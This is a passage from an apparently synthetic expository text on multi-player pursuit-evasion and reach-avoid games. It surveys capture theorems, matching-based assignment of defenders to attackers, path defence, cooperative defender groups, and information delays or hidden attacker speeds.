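| Two | 98.2% | 86.2% | 72.6% |
| Three | 96.6% | 86.4% | 76.4% |

The advantage was smallest in the complex region, where some passages were about as narrow as the capture radius and a pursuer running straight at the evader could also trap it. In a separate test with one pursuer, the area rule was usually slightly slower than a grid solution of the HJI equation. The area rule was faster in 29% of trials, which must be due to numerical error in the grid solution, since an exact HJI solution would be optimal.

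No capture theorem covers the non-convex regions. When an evader rounds a corner, it gets closer to many points beyond the corner, and a pursuer from another direction can't approach all of them as quickly, so the evader's safe area may grow. The rule also fails for pursuers slower than the evader. A slow pursuer blocks less of the field as it gets closer, so it would have to back away to shrink the area.

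Two human pursuers tried the rule against a human evader on a field of about 80 by 40 metres, using the phones from the BEARCAT testbed. Each pursuer's screen showed the evader's safe area, the pursuer's own part of the border and a recommended heading. GPS errors sometimes made the headings wrong, but the pursuers could still push the border towards the evader and coordinate without talking. They trapped and caught the evader in the game that Huang and colleagues describe in detail. The trials show that people can use the method, but not how much it helps, because no pursuers were tested without the display for comparison.

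*Intercepting Rogue Robots* (Pierson, Wang and Schwager, 2017) extended area minimisation to several evaders and proved that the pursuers capture all of them in a bounded convex region.

### Two lions, or three

The capture theorem needs a positive capture radius because of a result about an old puzzle, in which a lion chases a man of equal speed around a circular arena. In 1952, the mathematician Abram Besicovitch showed that the man can escape forever if the lion has to touch him, although the lion can get as close as it likes.

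Zhou, Shewchuk and colleagues, in *Smarter Lions* (2020), prove that two pursuers are enough to catch the evader in any bounded region without obstacles inside it, even if capture requires exact contact. Their strategy replaces area minimisation. In a convex region, one pursuer guards the vertical line through its position by staying level with the evader, and the other guards a horizontal line in the same way. Each uses its spare speed to push its line towards the evader.

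If the evader's velocity is (e_x, e_y) and everyone's top speed is 1, the pursuers have speeds of √(1 − e_y²) and √(1 − e_x²) left over. The squares of these speeds add up to at least 1, so the evader can't hold back both lines at once. Capture takes at most four times the region's diameter divided by the players' speed. In the 10-by-10 square, this limit is about 57 time units. For other regions without obstacles inside, the factor is about 6.8, and the diameter is the greatest distance between any two points, measured along the shortest route within the region.

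These limits are useful in a pure pursuit game but don't ensure that a target is protected. An attacker can cross the same square in about 14 time units, so it may win long before the pursuers are due to catch it.

Obstacles can make a third pursuer necessary. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which narrow tunnels form the edges of a dodecahedron, with three tunnels meeting at each junction. The evader waits at a junction until a pursuer is within half a tunnel's length, then flees down one of the other two tunnels. A second pursuer can't cover both, so two pursuers never catch it.

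Three pursuers can always catch the evader in a bounded planar region with a finite number of obstacles. Two of them guard paths that fence the evader in, while the third moves to a new path that divides the enclosure. Once the third is in place, the evader is confined to one part of the enclosure, and one of the first two pursuers is free to divide that part again. When no obstacles remain inside the enclosure, two pursuers finish the chase using the moving lines.

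With h obstacles, this takes at most about (10h + 13.7) times the diameter, again divided by speed. Earlier work proved that three pursuers are enough for polygonal obstacles when the players take turns. Zhou and colleagues allow curved obstacles and continuous movement, but their pursuers must know the evader's velocity as well as its position to capture it on exact contact. They conjecture that with a better strategy, the time would grow only logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

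## Many attackers against many defenders

Defenders facing several attackers have to decide who pursues whom. Chen and colleagues base that decision on the results of one-against-one games. They presented the method at two conferences in 2014 and published the full account in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in March 2017.

The game has N_A attackers and N_D defenders, and the attackers win if at least M of them reach the target. The full game is too large to solve exactly, so the goal is to find a number of attackers that the defenders can be sure of stopping.

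### Matching defenders to attackers

The method has three steps:

1. Find the winner of the one-against-one game for every attacker and defender.
2. Draw a graph with a dot for each player and a line from each defender to every attacker it beats.
3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines in which no player appears twice.

Fast algorithms for the third step have existed for decades. Suppose defender D1 beats attackers A1 and A2, while D2 beats only A1. If D1 is first paired with A1, D2 has no attacker left that it can beat. A matching algorithm looks for a chain of lines from an unpaired defender to an unpaired attacker, here D2–A1–D1–A2, and swaps the pairs along it, so that D2 takes A1 and D1 takes A2. When no such chain is left, the matching is as large as possible.

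Let m be the number of pairs in the matching. Each matched defender has a strategy that keeps its paired attacker from reaching the target, whatever that attacker does. No defender appears in two pairs, so all m can play their strategies at once. The other attackers can't interfere, because players in this model don't block each other and attackers can't harm defenders. Therefore, at most N_A − m of the N_A attackers can reach the target, even if they coordinate perfectly.

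The defenders are sure to win if m is greater than N_A − M. A smaller m doesn't mean the attackers win, since the defenders may be able to do better than the matching shows.

If all attackers have the same top speed and all defenders have the same top speed, every pair plays the same game from a different starting point, so one four-dimensional solution covers them all. With four players on each side, the program looks up 16 joint states in a single table. If every player had a different speed, it might need 16 tables, which would take about eight hours to compute at half an hour each.

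Because lookups are quick, the team can recompute the matching during play. As long as the matched defenders keep playing their winning strategies, each pair stays in a state from which the defender wins, so every line in the old matching is still in the new graph and m never falls. It grows if an attacker's mistake adds a useful line. A defender that catches its attacker becomes free to take another.

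### Path defence

Chen and colleagues also give a test called path defence, which takes less computation and needs only distances on a two-dimensional map. It applies when the defender is at least as fast as the attacker.

Two points on the outer boundary of the field, e_a and e_b, are connected by the shortest path that avoids obstacles. If this path separates the attacker from the target and the defender can stop the attacker from crossing it, the defender wins.

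With equal speeds and capture on contact, a defender already on the path can hold it if the attacker is farther than the defender from both ends, e_a and e_b. If the attacker is nearer to one end, it can run there first. If it is nearer to neither, it can't reach any point in between first either. If it could beat the defender to a point q between the defender and e_b, it could continue along the path and beat the defender to e_b, which contradicts the assumption. With a positive capture radius, the defender's distances are measured from the edge of its capture zone, which makes the path easier to hold.

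The condition amounts to the defender being between two points on the path, one as far from e_a as the attacker is and the other as far from e_b as the attacker is. Neither point can move faster than the attacker, so the defender can keep up with them and hold the path. If the attacker steps onto the path, both points are at its position, and so is the defender.

A defender that starts off the path must first reach it. Its best entry point is halfway between the marks, where the attacker is equally far from threatening either end. An entry point one metre closer to the defender shortens its run by at most one metre, but brings the attacker one metre closer to threatening an end. Since the defender is at least as fast as the attacker, the change doesn't help it.

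For example, suppose the path runs straight from (0,0) to (10,0) between two walls and the attacker is at (4,3). The attacker is 5 units from the left end and 6.71 from the right, so the marks are at x = 5 and x = 3.29. The best entry point is (4.15,0). If the players move at equal speeds, the defender must start within 0.85 units of it.

The exact solution gives the defender more wins. A defender at (4,−3) is the attacker's mirror image across the path and can hold the path by mirroring the attacker's moves, even though it starts 3 units from the entry point. Path defence misses this win because it requires the defender to make a predetermined run to the entry point and hold the path from there. The test is therefore conservative, meaning it can miss wins for the defender but never finds a false one. A strictly faster defender may also be able to hold paths that fail the distance condition.

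For a given target, the program tries many paths that just touch it, and for each one it finds the starting positions from which the defender can hold that path. Together, these are the positions from which the defender is known to win against an attacker at one particular spot. The paths depend only on the field and the target, so the program can reuse them for every attacker. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and extra defenders add almost nothing to it.

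### Four against four

Chen and colleagues tried both tests on a game with four attackers and four defenders in a square field with obstacles. All players had the same speed. The exact pairwise solution took about 30 minutes and gave m = 4, so no attacker could get through. From the same positions, path defence gave m = 3, which does not rule out one attacker getting through.

The right pairs were not obvious from the map. In the exact solution, D1 takes A1. If D2 took A1 instead, D1 would have to take A2, and D3 would have no attacker it was sure to beat.

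With 937 paths, path defence took about 60 seconds to find the paths and 30 seconds to compute the winning region for one attacker position, or about three minutes for all four attackers. With 30 paths, these times fell to 2.5 and 2.1 seconds, so four attackers would take about 11 seconds, and the region still covered more than 95% of the area found with 937. Once play begins, though, the exact table is faster because it covers every position, while path defence needs a new calculation whenever an attacker moves.

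They also simulated a game in which m started at 3. The attackers ignored the defenders and took the shortest route to the target that stayed 0.125 units clear of the obstacles. The unmatched defender went after the closest attacker. The program updated the matching every 0.005 seconds, and by 0.4 seconds m had risen to 4. From then on no attacker could get through, however well it played. If the attackers had played optimally from the start, they might have kept m at 3.

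### Two defenders who win only together

Matching does not account for wins that require two defenders to work together against one attacker. For example, suppose the target is the segment from (−3,0) to (3,0) on an open plane, with the attacker at (0,2) and the defenders at (−1,0) and (1,0). All three move at the same speed, and a defender captures the attacker on contact.

Either defender would lose alone. Against the defender at (−1,0), the attacker runs to (3,0), which is √13 (about 3.61) units from the attacker and 4 units from the defender. Against the other defender, the attacker runs to (−3,0).

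The two defenders win together. The left defender is closer than the attacker to every part of the target left of x = 1.5, and the right defender is closer to every part right of x = −1.5. If each defender mirrors the attacker across the line midway between itself and the attacker, the attacker can't cross either line without being caught. It must stay in the region where 4y > 3 + 2|x|, which is at least 0.75 units from the target.

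The graph for this game has no edges, so m = 0 and the matching bound does not rule out the attacker getting through. The error can be as large as the whole attacking team. If k copies of this game are spread far apart along the same line, the defenders can stop all k attackers, but the matching still has size zero.

### One defender against two attackers

Matching also assigns each defender only one attacker at a time, so when attackers outnumber defenders, it cannot guarantee that all of them are stopped. In *Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games*, Hu, Bui and Chen (2023) addressed this by solving the game of two attackers against one defender on a six-dimensional grid. Because the defender usually catches the attackers one after the other, they count the game as won by the defender once it has caught one attacker and is in a position from which it can beat the other.

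The calculation took about an hour and a half and 20 gigabytes of memory, even with only 30 grid points per dimension. An integer program, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, then assigns attackers to defenders. Each defender can be assigned up to two attackers, provided it beats both in the three-player game, and each attacker is assigned to at most one defender.

Hu and colleagues compared the two methods in three simulated games. The attackers took the shortest route to the target, and the defenders were 1.5 times as fast as the attackers.

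| Attackers | Defenders | Caught with matching | Caught with the integer program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

In the smallest game, the defender could beat either attacker one-on-one. Matching assigned it to one of them, and chasing that attacker left it too far away to stop the other. The integer program doesn't help in the example with two defenders and one attacker, because it never assigns two defenders to the same attacker.

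### Groups of faster defenders

Rui Yan and colleagues point out that defenders in the matching method cooperate only when they choose their attackers (Yan, Shi and Zhong, 2019, *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers*; journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, 2020). They derive formulas for the boundary between winning and losing positions when a group of defenders faces one attacker. Their formulas assume a bounded convex region of the plane, with a straight line separating the target from the rest. All defenders move at one speed, all attackers move at a lower one, and a defender captures an attacker on contact.

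The formulas rest on a result from Isaacs' book. If a defender is κ times as fast as an attacker, with κ greater than 1, the points that the attacker can reach first form a disc with

centre = (κ²x_A − x_D) / (κ² − 1) and radius = κ|x_A − x_D| / (κ² − 1).

Against a group, the attacker can safely reach only the points in every defender's disc. The group wins if this overlap doesn't touch the target.

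For example, suppose the target is everything on or below the line y = 0. The attacker starts at (0,10) with speed 1, and the defenders start at (−18,0) and (18,0) with speed 2. If the left defender plays alone, the attacker can run to (6,0) in 11.7 time units, while the defender needs 12. The right defender can reach that point in 6. The overlap of the two discs stays almost one unit above the line, so the defenders win together, although either would lose alone.

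Yan, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, extended this to three dimensions, with a plane as the edge of the target. The journal *Automatica* published the work in 2022. Players may have different speeds and defenders may have different capture radii, but every defender must be faster than every attacker. There are no obstacles. The attacker can safely reach a point x if

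|x − x_D| − κ|x − x_A| − r > 0

for every defender in the group, where r is that defender's capture radius. By the time the attacker gets to x, the defender has covered κ|x − x_A|, and it must still be more than r away.

The defenders all head for the interception point, which is the point of this region closest to the target. Yan and colleagues prove that the interception point then never gets closer to the target. It stays where it is if the attacker runs straight at it, and otherwise moves away from the target. They also prove that any group of defenders that can stop an attacker contains three who can do it without the rest. A short optimisation finds the interception point exactly, even though the joint state of three defenders and an attacker has 12 dimensions.

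### Choosing the groups

Limiting groups to three members keeps the number of possible groups manageable. A team of ten defenders has 175 possible groups of up to three members, compared with 1,023 of all sizes. Assigning the groups is still difficult because no defender can belong to two of them. Yan and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of players.

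A faster procedure assigns single defenders to attackers first, then pairs of the remaining defenders, then groups of three. It always stops at least a third as many attackers as the best assignment would, or at least half as many if the best assignment uses no groups of three. Suppose defender D1 can stop attacker A1 alone, D3 and D4 can stop A1 together, and only D1 and D2 together can stop A2. The procedure assigns D1 to A1 and leaves no way to stop A2, although D3 and D4 could have stopped A1 while D1 and D2 stopped A2.

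Several assignments may stop the same number of attackers. In *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games*, Vijay (2026) breaks such ties by choosing the assignment whose interception points have the greatest total distance from the target. In 35 simulated games with three defenders and ten attackers, this raised the average number of captures from 3.20 to 3.91. Speeds varied within each team, but the defenders were always faster. Three defenders can take on at most three attackers at once, so captures beyond the third require defenders to move on to new attackers. More than half of the games came from families that Vijay designed to expose the weakness of the older procedure, so the average gain may be smaller in ordinary games.

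### Obstacles and a way home

Yan, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles*, brought groups to fields with obstacles. The target is a convex polygon, the defenders are faster, and a capture requires a clear line between the two players. They prove that the defenders win in any of three situations:

- A defender is close to the attacker and can catch it before either of them reaches an obstacle or the attacker reaches the target.
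- Every defender in the group has a clear view of the whole target, and the attacker's safe region would not extend into the target even if there were no obstacles. Two defenders are always enough in this case.
- A single defender can run to a corner of an obstacle that has a clear view of the whole target, and from there it would win against an attacker anywhere that the attacker could have reached by then.

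An integer program assigns single defenders and pairs of defenders to attackers, and repeats the assignment during play. The number of attackers already caught plus the number the defenders are sure to stop never falls. Each simulated game took less than a minute to compute. The conditions used to identify a win are sufficient but not necessary, so they leave some positions undecided. In particular, they ignore cooperation between two defenders if one of them can't see the whole target.

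The matching method also applies to capture-the-flag if each attacker has to bring a flag home itself, because the method only requires knowing who wins each one-against-one game. *Two-Player Reconnaissance Game with Half-Planar Target and Retreat Regions* splits the one-against-one game into an approach and a retreat, and solves each phase analytically.

### Equal speeds and hidden speeds

The results for faster defenders don't cover the example with two defenders and a segment, where all speeds are equal. At equal speeds, the attacker's safe region is no longer a disc and can extend forever. A single defender can protect an infinite plane against an equally fast attacker only if the line between them is perpendicular to the plane, so groups matter even more than when defenders are faster. *Construction of the Barrier for Reach-Avoid Differential Games in Three-Dimensional Space* (2019)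 gives an analytical solution for three defenders against one attacker when all have the same speed and the target lies beyond a plane.

All of these methods need accurate information about the attackers. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) considers defenders that learn the attackers' positions late, and includes simulations of two defenders against one attacker and three against three. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) considers attackers with different speeds that the defenders don't know. An attacker can hide its top speed by moving slowly at first, and a small error in the defenders' estimate of that speed can change who wins. In the example with defenders at (−18,0) and (18,0), the defenders beat an attacker with a top speed of 1. If its top speed is 1.2, it can run straight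 down to the target in 8.3 time units, while each defender needs 9.
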